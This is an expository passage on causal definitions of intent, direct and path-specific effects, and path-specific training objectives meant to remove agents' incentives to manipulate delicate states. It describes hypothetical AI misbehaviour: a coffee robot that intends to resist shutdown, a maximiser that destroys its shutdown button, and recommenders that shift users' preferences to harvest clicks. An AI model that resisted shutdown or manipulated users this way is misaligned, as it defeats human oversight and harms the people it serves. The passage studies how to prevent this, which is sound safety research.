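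In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, which it does. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start it, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

The same test distinguishes the farmer from the poacher. The farmer's utility is still G − 0.1 × A, the crop minus a small penalty for pumping, and the poacher's is D − 0.1 × A. On a dry, hot day, running the pump gives each of them a utility of 0.9. The table shows the utility each would get from leaving it off if one outcome were guaranteed.

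| Guaranteed with the pump off | Worth to the farmer | Worth to the poacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The crop grows | 1 | 0 |
| The river runs low | 0 | 1 |
| The fish die | 0 | 1 |

An outcome counts as intended if its entry is at least 0.9. The farmer intends only the crop, while the poacher intends both the dead fish and the low river, which he values only as a way of killing them.

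So the test counts both means and ends as intended. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. It intends to get the beans, to operate the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were already certain. English law treats means similarly. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites the case of a defendant who bribed a mayor only to expose corruption. The court still found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

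The test applies to particular outcomes, not to whole variables. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and none without it, and the patient dies. The robot intended to influence whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death. Guaranteeing death without surgery would still leave withholding surgery worse than operating, because operating offers a chance of survival.

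The test also depends on what the agent believes. In an old example from the philosophy of action, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend this death, although he wanted his uncle dead.

### Several reasons, and luck

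Guaranteeing one outcome at a time is not enough when an agent has several reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would be enough to make her give. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter.

Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could have one of the benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If she could have two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would keep it. Under the refined test, she intends an outcome if it belongs to a *set* of outcomes that would make the alternative at least as good, and no smaller set within it would do. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. She does not intend the newsletter,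 because any set that works with the newsletter in it also works without it.

The test must also account for luck. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but sometimes a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks its course at random. If that course leads into the minefield, the spy wanted the outcome but did not cause it. The test therefore has to guarantee an outcome only in some settings of the exogenous variables.

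Ward and colleagues do this with a *contextual intervention*. It replaces a variable's function in the chosen settings and leaves the original function in place in all the others. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if there are a set of variables that includes it, and a set of settings for each variable, such that

E(utility under π) ≤ E(utility under π̂, with the chosen variables held at their values under π in the chosen settings).

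The setting in question must be one of those chosen for the outcome's variable, and dropping any variable or setting must break the inequality.

A farmer who pumps every day, whatever the weather, has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for never pumping. If the crop were guaranteed to grow on dry, cool days only, the expected utility of never pumping would be 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, still below 0.9. If it were guaranteed to grow on all dry days, the expected utility would be 1. Guaranteeing growth on rainy days as well would change nothing, since the crop grows then anyway. The farmer therefore intends the crop to grow on dry days but does not intentionally cause its growth on rainy days, even though the pump is running.

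Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, meaning that the decision made a difference in that particular case. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot affect.

### What the graph can rule out

Some outcomes cannot be intended, whatever numbers the model uses. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision to the outcome and another leads from the outcome to its utility. In the arson example, such a path runs from the fire through the insurance money to Bob's utility. Alice's car is downstream of the fire, but no directed path leads from it to Bob's utility. Likewise, in the farmer's graph, no directed path leads from the low river or the dead fish to the farmer's utility.

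Everitt and colleagues had already found the same condition for a related concept, the *instrumental control incentive*. This is present when an agent's decision can change its utility by way of a particular variable X. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}, which is easiest to read from the inside out. X_d is the value that X would have if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took that value while the decision itself, and everything that does not depend on X, stayed as they were. Given what the agent has observed, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some decision d gives

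E(U_{X_d}) ≠ E(U).

Suppose the farmer sees a dry sky and runs the pump, for a utility of 0.9. With the pump off, the crop would have failed and the river would have been high. We now keep the pump running and give one variable at a time the value it would have had with the pump off. A failed crop lowers the utility to −0.1, so there is an incentive to control the crop. A high river leaves the utility at 0.9, so there is no incentive to control the river.

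Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility variable. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X_d is the same as X for every d. If no directed path leads from X to the utility, then changing X does not change the utility. In both cases, replacing X with X_d leaves the utility unchanged, so there is no incentive. Conversely, they show that whenever a path through X exists, one can choose functions along it that pass the decision's influence to the utility.

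The criterion for intention is the same because both definitions hold a variable X at the value it would take under a different decision and then look at the utility. If either part of the path is missing, holding X at that value does not change the utility, so X is never needed in a minimal set of reasons. If the path is complete, the same kind of construction yields a model in which the agent acts only for the effect its decision has on utility through X.

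"Admits" means only that some model with this graph has the incentive. In the river example, the crop grows on a rainy day with or without the pump, so the farmer has no incentive to control the crop, even though the graph still contains the path from pump to crop to utility. A missing path, by contrast, rules out the incentive for every choice of functions and probabilities, provided that the graph itself is right. Everitt and colleagues add that the graph cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

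An agent can also have an incentive to control a variable without intending the effect its action has on it. Suppose the farmer comes to like the fish a little, and the utility becomes G − 0.1 × A − 0.2 × D. Pumping on a dry, hot day is now worth 0.7, which is still better than leaving the pump off. It would be worth 0.9 if the fish fared as they would have with the pump off, so there is an incentive to control the fish. But the farmer does not intend their deaths, since guaranteeing dead fish with the pump off would only make that option worse. An incentive to control a variable may therefore be an incentive to protect it. Training an agent to have no such incentive removes its reason to protect the variable as well as its reason to manipulate it.

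### The earlier definition and its flaw

Ward and colleagues built on a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. It has two stages. An agent *intends to affect* a variable if the variable belongs to a minimal set with the following property: once the variables in the set have the values that the action would give them, some alternative action is at least as good. The agent then *intends to bring about* a particular value if

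- the agent intends to affect the variable;
- the value is a possible result of the action;
- no other possible result has a higher expected utility.

The alternatives come from a reference set, which plays much the same role as the default action did for impact penalties. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the choice of reference set can change which effects count as intended. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. If the reference is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the reference is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the same money there. Comparing an action with every alternative can also give the wrong result. Suppose a philanthropist picks a programme that funds five schools and four clinics over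 one that funds two schools and five clinics. If the second programme is in the reference set, he intends to support only the schools. If doing nothing is the sole reference, he intends to support both.

Ward and colleagues identify a flaw in the earlier definition, which requires an intended result to be the best one possible. Their example is an app whose user sometimes falls asleep with it running, which counts as watching. Another version of the river example has the same problem. Rain gives a harvest of 2 regardless of the pump, and a dry season gives 1 with the pump and 0 without it. A farmer who has to decide before knowing the weather runs the pump. The best possible harvest is 2, so under the earlier definition the farmer intends a harvest of 2, which only rain can produce, and does not intend the harvest of 1, which was the only reason to pump. The contextual intervention reverses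 both results because it tests for reasons one setting at a time.

Under both definitions, what an agent intends still depends on the choice of variables. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the loop variant, the side track rejoins the main one, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision, the death and whether the trolley stops, whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, since the collision alone stops the trolley. If the model has a single variable for being hit and killed, whoever pulls the lever intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest the second model for someone who cannot imagine the collision without the death.

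*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses a version of this difficulty in logic, "the problem of side-effects", which arises when a logic of intention makes agents intend too much. If agents intend whatever they know to be equivalent to something they intend, then they also intend any side effect they foresee and cannot avoid. A causal model avoids this by holding either the intended outcome or the side effect fixed and letting the other vary, but only if the model represents them as separate variables.

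### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can read a utility function or beliefs directly from most trained systems, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their test. An observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions at best approximately. The behavioural version also applies so widely that a thermostat passes it, because it stops heating if something else keeps the room warm.

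Ward and colleagues tried the test on two kinds of system. One was a reinforcement learning agent playing CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues reinterpreted existing results here, and they note that it was not feasible to check every minimal set of outcomes, which the definition requires.

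The second system was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Here the intervention was a change to the prompt, and a reply with a different meaning counted as a change of policy.

| Situation | Outcome guaranteed in the prompt | Change in GPT-4's reply |
|---|---|---|
| User asks about aspirin for a suspected heart attack | an ambulance is on its way | stops urging the user to call for help and recommends aspirin |
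| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | user says "banana" | stops hinting |
| The same | user says "apple" instead | none, keeps hinting at bananas |
| User asks for a translation of French instructions for the explosive C-4 | user already knows how to make C-4 | refuses to translate |

In another version of the banana game, the instructions stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". This is consistent with treating the means to an intended outcome as intended too.

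Ward and colleagues present these exchanges as demonstrations and report no success rates, so the exchanges show how to apply the test but don't establish how reliable it is. The banana game is the most convincing because the "apple" prompt serves as a control, showing that not every change of wording leads to a new strategy. The heart attack example has no such control.

In the C-4 example, the test taken literally implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new prompt named C-4, as in the case of Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have known all along, and the new prompt changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The intervention was supposed to change one fact about the world, but it may also have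 changed the model's beliefs or goals.

Two later papers extend these ideas but report no comparable experiment. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to the people who design training methods, who intend an outcome if they chose the algorithm's structure in order to cause it. *Model-Free RL Agents* argues that systems that learn which actions lead to reward, without predicting the consequences of those actions, could still meet a legal definition of intent. Under that definition, the agent must want an outcome, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper proposes that a reward can stand in for wanting, and the effect of training on the choice of action can stand in for belief, though it concedes that this may be "stretching belief too far".

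### Using people as means

The distinction between means and side effects also matters in ethics. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, use acyclic causal models to express Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Their models specify the goals of each action and whom each event affects, for better or worse. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

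They give two readings of "treated as a means":

- **Reading 1:** the person is affected by the action, or by a consequence of it, that in turn causes one of the goals;
- **Reading 2:** the person is affected by the action or by any of its consequences, whether or not it contributes to a goal.

In the ordinary trolley problem, the death of the one person does nothing to save the five, so under Reading 1 that person is not a means and pulling the lever is permissible. Under Reading 2, the person is a means, and pulling the lever is not permissible because no goal of the action benefits them. The two readings also disagree about the river example if a neighbour lives off the fish. Pumping is permissible under Reading 1 because the neighbour's loss plays no part in growing the crop, but it is not permissible under Reading 2.

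Reading 1 is close to Ward and colleagues' test, since it picks out events that lie between the action and its goal, but the modeller has to write the goals down, whereas Ward and colleagues work them out from the agent's utility. Reading 2 removes the exemption for side effects and is extremely demanding. Lindner and Bentzen point out that, under it, anyone who takes a taxi would need to have the driver's earnings among their goals.

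Their rule can also forbid actions that harm nobody. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because seeing her happy will please Celia, the rule forbids it because he uses Alice as a means and her happiness is not one of his goals. Giving her the flowers becomes permissible if he also wants Alice to be happy.

### Harms that are certain but unintended

The main objection to this view is that it excuses too much. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

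Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, writes this as a causal model. The bomb causes the explosion, which causes both the insurance payment and the deaths. The owner values the payment at 100, the deaths at some negative number k, and going shopping instead at 1. The bombing is therefore worth 100 + k. If the payment were certain without the bomb, shopping would be worth 101, which is more than 100 + k, so he intends the payment. If the deaths, but not the payment, were certain without the bomb, shopping would be worth 1 + k, which is less than 100 + k however bad the deaths are. He therefore does not intend the deaths, however likely the bomb is to cause them.

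Courts still hold him responsible, because they recognise *oblique* or *indirect* intent, which covers side effects that the defendant knew were practically inevitable. In England and Wales, a jury may find the intention needed for murder if death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty" as a result of the defendant's actions and he knew it. The US Model Penal Code has a similar category of acting "knowingly", which ranks just below acting on purpose.

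Ashton adds this to the causal definitions by means of a threshold C between 0 and 1. Given that the agent intends some outcome, it obliquely intends a separate side effect if either of two probabilities exceeds C:

- the probability of the side effect under the action;
- the probability of the side effect under the action, given that the intended outcome occurs.

The second condition covers effects that are unlikely overall but certain if the agent achieves his aim. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But if the owner gets his money, they will certainly have died, so he obliquely intends their deaths. Direct intent doesn't require a likely outcome either, since an assassin who fires from very far away still intends to kill, even though he will probably miss.

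In the river example, with the threshold C set at 0.95, a farmer who pumps under a dry sky obliquely intends the low river, because it is certain. The fish die on only half of such days, so their deaths are not obliquely intended unless the farmer has also noticed that the day is hot. On a hot day, a farmer who hasn't checked the temperature therefore gets a more lenient verdict than one who has.

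This is a particular problem for artificial agents. Ashton observes that some learning algorithms make no explicit predictions about the results of their actions, and that a system might avoid a finding of intent by misjudging probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case involving blame. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, they would judge his blame using the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

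Oblique intent makes no use of the agent's utility, so a court does not have to establish what an algorithm values. But it also counts trivial effects as intended. Ashton notes that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. It also wrongly treats some people as intending harm, such as a father who throws his child from the window of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury and that the fire would kill the child. Ashton reports a proposal to exempt results that it was the person's purpose to avoid. Surgeons, who often knowingly cause injury to save a life, need some similar protection.

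The doctrine of double effect is the traditional way to handle such cases. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, an action is permissible if its good effects outweigh its bad ones, and the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones as either an end or a means. Read strictly, the doctrine forbids amputating a leg to save the patient's life, because the harm is a means. Lindner and Bentzen's version of Kant's rule allows the amputation because the patient benefits from the goal.

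The bomber meets the doctrine's condition on intention but fails its condition that the good outweigh the harm. So even under the best-known defence of the distinction between means and side effects, unintended harm counts against an action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise keep blame separate from intention. They measure blame for an outcome by how much more likely the action made it than an alternative would have, and reduce the blame if the alternative would have placed a heavy burden on the agent. By this measure, the bomber is fully to blame for the deaths. Constant pumping has a blame score of 0.35 for the harm to the fish before any such reduction, equal to its total effect, even though the farmer never meant to harm them.

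## Separating effects by the path that carries them

Suppose the farmer sells the crop at a market where the only other seller is a neighbour downstream. If the river runs low, the neighbour's crop fails and the farmer's crop sells for twice the price. On a dry day, pumping then increases the farmer's income by growing the farmer's crop and also by ruining the neighbour's, which raises the price.

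Let N be 1 if the neighbour's crop fails, so that N = L, and let the farmer's utility be G × (1 + N) − 0.1 × A. On a dry day, pumping gives a utility of 1.9 and leaving the pump off gives 0. By the test of Ward and colleagues, the farmer intends both the growth of their own crop and the failure of the neighbour's, because leaving the pump off would be at least as good only if both were guaranteed. But the farmer would also have pumped for their own crop alone, which would give a utility of 0.9.

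The third proposal restricts the paths by which an action may earn its reward. The farmer may profit from growing a crop but not from the neighbour's loss. Under this rule, it is acceptable for the neighbour's crop to fail as a side effect of watering the field, unless the extra profit from that failure is part of what makes pumping worthwhile. Applying the rule requires a way to divide the effect of pumping on income between the two paths.

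Discrimination law already separates effects by path. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, observes that an employer accused of sex discrimination has to show that sex did not influence hiring directly. The case does not concern any influence sex had through the applicants' qualifications.

### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore affects recovery along a direct arrow and along a path through headaches and aspirin. The following numbers are invented for a case in which nothing else influences both aspirin use and recovery.

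| | Share who take aspirin | Recover without aspirin | Recover with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Drug | 70% | 50% | 80% |

With the drug, 71% of patients recover (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71). Without it, 32% do, so the total effect is 0.39.

The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of the drug when everyone's aspirin intake is fixed at the same level. It is 0.2 if nobody takes aspirin and 0.4 if everybody does. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during the treatment needs both figures.

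A manufacturer who has found a way to make the drug without the headaches needs a different figure, because some patients would still take aspirin for other reasons. The *natural direct effect* is the effect of the drug when each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken without it. Write Z(a) for the value of the intermediate variable under action a, and Y(a, z) for the outcome under action a with the intermediate variable at z. Then

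natural direct effect = E[Y(a, Z(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀, Z(a₀))].

Here it equals 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the new version should raise recovery by 24 percentage points instead of 39. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland introduced this effect in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl renamed it.

The *natural indirect effect* withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it:

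natural indirect effect = E[Y(a₀, Z(a))] − E[Y(a₀, Z(a₀))].

Among untreated patients, aspirin raises recovery by 0.1, and the drug would lead an extra 50% of them to take aspirin, so the indirect effect is 0.05. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables fixed can block the path through aspirin but not the direct arrow.

The two natural effects add up to 0.29, which is 0.10 less than the total, because the drug and the aspirin work better together and neither natural effect includes this gain. The two effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from drug to no drug. If patients stayed on the drug but went back to their old aspirin habits, recovery would fall by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the total effect is 0.24 +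 0.15 = 0.39.

The gap between the total effect and the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects can be as large as the total effect itself. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The natural direct effect is zero because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the disease.

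### Any chosen set of paths

Removing only the headaches that the drug causes means disabling the arrow from the drug to headache while every variable remains free to vary. The intervention do(headache = 0) would also remove headaches that have other causes. Pearl generalises the method of disabling one arrow to any set of arrows. His method divides each variable's incoming arrows into those on the chosen paths and those that are not. Arrows on the chosen paths transmit current values, and the others transmit the values that their variables would have had under the default action. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model.

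The same variable can then have its current value along one arrow and its default value along another. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. To study how antibiotics interact with AZT, one might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. The pneumonia caused by AZT would still endanger patients, but it would not lead to any antibiotics.

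### What experiments can and cannot measure

Natural effects combine two situations that never occur together, such as a patient who takes the drug but has the aspirin habits of someone who does not. Like other counterfactuals, they are out of an experimenter's reach for any single patient, but averages are easier to obtain. If the exogenous variables are independent and the action shares no causes with the intermediate variable, Pearl shows that

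natural direct effect = Σ [E(Y | a, z) − E(Y | a₀, z)] P(z | a₀),

where the sum runs over the values z of the intermediate variable. This is the calculation that gave 0.24. It averages the controlled direct effects, weighting each by how common that level of aspirin is without the drug.

For other sets of paths there may be no such formula. Avin and colleagues prove that a path-specific effect can't in general be computed from experiments, however many there are, if the graph contains a *recanting witness*. This is a variable W, other than the action, with

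- a chosen path from the action to W;
- a chosen path from W to the outcome;
- another path from W to the outcome that is blocked.

The witness, W, behaves along one path as if the agent had acted and along the other as if the agent had not. In the AZT example, the witness is pneumonia. If the question is about painkillers instead of antibiotics, there is no witness, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

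The proof uses two models that give the same results for every experiment but different path-specific effects. In a medical version, a drug raises the share of patients with pneumonia from one third to two thirds. Doctors give antibiotics to exactly the patients with pneumonia. Pneumonia and antibiotics each always cause nausea, and half of all other patients have nausea anyway. The path-specific effect depends on how many patients would have nausea if they took the drug and received antibiotics accordingly, but pneumonia itself acted on nausea as it would have without the drug.

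In the first model, the drug gives pneumonia to everyone who would have escaped it and prevents it in everyone who would have had it. Each patient has either pneumonia without the drug or antibiotics with the drug, so all of them feel sick. In the second model, a third of patients get pneumonia regardless, a third get it only with the drug, and a third never get it. Half of the last group do not feel sick, so 5/6 of all patients do. As with Ted's lung cancer, the experiments show how many people are affected under each action but not whether they are the same people.

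Conversely, Avin and colleagues prove that experiments determine a path-specific effect if there is no recanting witness and the exogenous variables are independent. In linear models, path-specific effects can be computed even with a recanting witness. For ordinary direct and indirect effects, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) puts the condition more simply: the action must not influence any common cause of the intermediate variable and the outcome.

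Some statisticians are wary of these quantities even where the condition holds. Didelez (2026) groups natural effects with certain definitions of harm as "cross-world" concepts, which require assumptions about how one person's outcomes under different actions are related. Her slides also describe an approach to causality that uses only the probabilities under each intervention, which can express controlled direct effects but not cross-world concepts.

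This difficulty affects auditors who use path-specific effects to check algorithms for discrimination. The Alan Turing Institute's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* warns that, when there are unmeasured common causes, auditors can often calculate only upper and lower bounds on the discrimination along a given path. An arrow missing from the causal graph is worse, because auditors may then certify an unfair system and the method would not reveal the mistake.

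### Rewarding an agent along some paths only

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns path-specific effects into a training objective. It addresses *delicate* states, which are parts of the environment that are hard to write a reward for and easily damaged by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer may have no ethical way to rank them, and a system with an incentive to change them could make them worse.

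They give several other reasons why a reward might not help. The designer may have only a vague idea of what is desirable. The delicate state may be the mechanism that delivers the reward, so an agent that tampered with it might also remove the penalty for tampering. The state may be a market price, which the law forbids anyone to influence deliberately. Or it may be someone else's responsibility, just as politics is not a judge's job.

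One solution is to leave the delicate state out of the agent's reasons for acting. Let Z be the delicate state, U the agent's total reward (its return), and a₀ the default action. Assume the agent's later choices follow a fixed policy. The objective follows from Pearl's definition in four steps.

1. Keep every arrow except those that carry the action's influence into Z, whether directly or through other variables.
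2. The blocked arrows pass on the values they would have had under a₀. The delicate state therefore takes the value Z(a₀), whatever the agent does.
3. The path-specific effect of action a is its total effect in this modified model, U(a, Z(a₀)) − U(a₀, Z(a₀)).
4. The second term is the same for every action, so the agent only has to maximise U(a, Z(a₀)).

The designer computes each action's return as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under the default. The modified graph has no directed path from the action to Z, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on Z by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues.

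In the farmer's case, Z is the neighbour's crop and the default is to leave the pump off. The table gives the value of pumping on a dry day at two different costs. Not pumping has a value of 0.

| Cost of pumping | Full utility | Neighbour's crop as under the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9, so pump | 0.9, so pump |
| 1.5 | 0.5, so pump | −0.5, so leave the pump off |

When pumping costs 1.5, the farmer gains from it only because it ruins the neighbour, so a farmer with the path-specific objective stops pumping. When it costs 0.1, the benefit to the farmer's own crop is enough to justify it, so the farmer still pumps, the river runs low and the neighbour's crop fails as before. The objective does not remove the real arrow from river to neighbour or penalise its use. A penalty on every change would have counted the neighbour's loss against pumping at either cost.

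### An earlier version and its fixed points

The idea of ignoring one channel is older. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah. Let B be the channel to ignore and C the outcome. For two probability distributions d and d′ over actions, Taylor defines

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

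The channel responds as if the agent followed d, while the rest of the world responds to d′. A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d. The default is thus the agent's own behaviour, so finding an optimal policy means finding a fixed point.

Taylor's example is a system with a shutdown button, where B is whether someone presses it. If nobody presses it, utility is the number of paperclips made. If somebody does, utility rewards shutting down.

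| Action | Button in fact | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | pressed by a human | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | not pressed | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and get 9. Under Taylor's rule, destroying the button is never best, because making 10 paperclips is better if the button's state stays the same. But no other single action is optimal either. If the system makes 10 paperclips, the button is pressed, so it should have shut down. If it shuts down, the button is not pressed, so it should have made paperclips. The only optimal policy is to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half. The system then expects a utility of 5 but always gets 0, because it makes paperclips exactly when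 the button is pressed and shuts down exactly when it is not.

A comment on the post points out another weakness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and the system sees the result before choosing what to make. It should use this information, but Taylor's formula draws B independently of that result. The system therefore ignores the coin and always makes whichever product has the higher value.

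The objective of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt avoids both problems in principle. The designer chooses the default separately from the policy under training, so there is no fixed point to find. The objective also uses the same values of the exogenous variables in the actual and default cases. If a coin lands so that the button will be pressed, the button would also be pressed under the default action, unless that action would have prevented it.

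Keeping them the same has a cost, because it makes the objective a cross-world quantity. Over more than one time step, there is also a recanting witness. The ordinary, non-delicate part of the state after the first action affects the reward both directly and by changing the delicate state later on, and the objective blocks only the second route. The effect therefore can't be found by experiment. (The 2022 paper restates the theorem of Avin and colleagues with an extra "no" that reverses its meaning, but goes on to name this witness correctly.)

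In a simulator, the designer knows the functions and can compute the effect anyway. Outside a simulator, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to approximate Z(a₀). The designer can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself, or freeze the state at its present value. Freezing the state matches an earlier proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a system for the clicks it would get from a frozen model of the user's preferences. All three approximations remove the incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. An inaccurate estimate can still make the agent misjudge the value of its actions.

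### The two experiments of 2022

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tested the objective on a small path-blocking task in which an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long route was worth 1 and the short route was worth 10, but a person stood on the short route, and the agent could push the person into a river. The person's position was the delicate state.

The standard agent pushed the person into the river, took the short way and earned 10. Subtracting 11 for the push gave it a corrected return of −1. The path-specific agent computed its rewards as if the person were still on the path, so it gained nothing by pushing. It took the long way and earned 1, with or without the correction.

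In a second version, the agent acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short way, because the delicate state had already changed and the agent was no longer using it as a means. Its average return was 1.43, or 0.9 after the correction. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt count this flexibility as an advantage, since an agent that always took the long way would have had a lower corrected score. However, the agent benefits from its own accident, and nothing in its objective makes it help the person out. The researchers acknowledge that designers could have penalised pushing directly in such a simple world, so the task mainly shows how the calculation works.

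The second experiment used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation. Small neural networks recommended 10 types of article to 10 types of user and earned a reward for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and every user grew more interested in whatever they were shown. At regular intervals, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. This selection favoured networks that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

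Users' preferences counted as delicate state, but their loyalty did not, because building loyalty through good recommendations seemed legitimate. When choosing which networks to copy, the path-specific versions scored each one as if preferences had followed a default course. In one version, preferences stayed at their starting values. In another, they drifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic. In the third, they followed a simulation of what would have happened under random recommendations.

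Over 100 runs, all three estimates slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. Simulating the default policy did marginally better than the two cruder estimates. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Training took less than 15% longer. But preferences kept drifting in every version, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender shows users more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes even if the system isn't rewarded for doing so.

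The same simulation showed that a fix can appear to work for the wrong reason. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had proposed moving the networks between groups of users, so that a network would not benefit from the preferences it had shaped. Preferences drifted little at first, but only because the networks learned more slowly. Swapping eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

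### Stability

The recommender experiment shows why removing an incentive can't by itself guarantee safety. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a state *stable* if unmotivated influence is unlikely to damage it. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if used as a mallet. Similarly, making a user type out a command before deleting a folder of code prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants the code gone.

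The path-specific objective protects only stable states. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions. One example of harmful behaviour by an unmotivated agent shows that a state is unstable, but showing that it is stable requires ruling out every harmful behaviour such an agent might produce. The neighbour's crop in the river example is unstable because, at the lower cost of pumping, the farmer ruins it without wanting to.

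Instability is most serious when the harmful change regularly accompanies the behaviour that earns the reward. Suppose the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them. A system rewarded only for interest, with the user's beliefs held at their default, would still choose those articles. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call such changes *incentivised side effects* and leave them to future work.

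Armstrong and Gorman had already analysed such a case in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A company matches a new player of an online game with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, overrates the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the company could have its system predict what players would buy if their opinion of the weapons had not changed.

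This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Based on the player's original opinion, the system predicts that the player will buy the plain sword whichever opponent it picks, so it gains nothing by picking the flashy one.

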